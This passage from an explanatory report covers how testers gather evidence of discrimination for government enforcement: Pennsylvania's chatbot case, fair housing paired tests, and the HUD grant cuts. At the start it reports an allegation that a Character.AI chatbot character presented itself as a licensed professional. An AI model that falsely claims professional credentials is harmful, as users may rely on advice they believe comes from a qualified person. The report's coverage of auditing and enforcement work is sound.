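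Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI began with a sock-puppet test of a chatbot from a single account. A small test suits this claim because the state can argue that a chatbot character presented itself as a licensed professional without showing how often this happens.

Governments can also use evidence that private testers collected. The D.C. Attorney General accused landlords of falsely telling voucher holders that advertised apartments were gone, citing a paired test by the Equal Rights Center, a local nonprofit. The attorney general also joined the center's own suit. *DC AG, Civil Rights Group Settle Voucher Bias Claims* (Monterose, 2023) reports that the defendants agreed to pay $235,000. They included Entrata, which makes property management software, and the companies that owned and managed the housing.

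The federal government has its own testers. In a 2024 complaint, the Department of Justice accused the home builder Toll Brothers of failing to make new buildings accessible to disabled people. Some of the evidence came from the department's Fair Housing Testing Program.

An auditor who takes results to an agency gives up control over what happens next. The agency may have other priorities, may take years, or may settle for less than the auditor wanted. It will usually want to repeat the test with its own staff, who can testify about what they saw. The auditor can make this easier by handing over the prompts, the account settings and the original records, and by pointing out the test's weaknesses before the company does.

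### The dispute over federal money for testing

Many housing groups pay for their tests with grants from HUD, the federal housing department. In February 2025, HUD canceled 78 of these grants to 66 organizations, worth about $30 million in total. It told the groups that the grants no longer fit its priorities.

Four of the groups sued in Massachusetts. They argued that Congress had set the money aside for fair-housing work and that HUD could not cancel it with a vague reference to priorities. The government answered that the dispute was about contracts and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Richard Stearns temporarily restored the grants in March. In April the Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from the government in a case about teacher-training grants, and Stearns withdrew his order. In these orders, neither court decided whether HUD had been entitled to cancel the grants.

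The administration then proposed in its 2026 budget to end the grant program. In April 2025, the president had also directed federal agencies by executive order to give low priority to disparate-impact cases. Private plaintiffs can still bring such cases, because the Supreme Court accepted the theory under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But a federal agency is now less likely to take up a complaint like Richardson's.

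The cuts matter because private groups do most of this work. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which represents them and so has an interest in the figure, says they handled about three-quarters of US housing discrimination complaints in 2023. Questioning a leasing bot costs much less than sending two people to view an apartment, so a group with a smaller budget could still test many landlords' bots. Paying for the counselors would be harder, and their work now gives the group its best chance of establishing standing in federal court.
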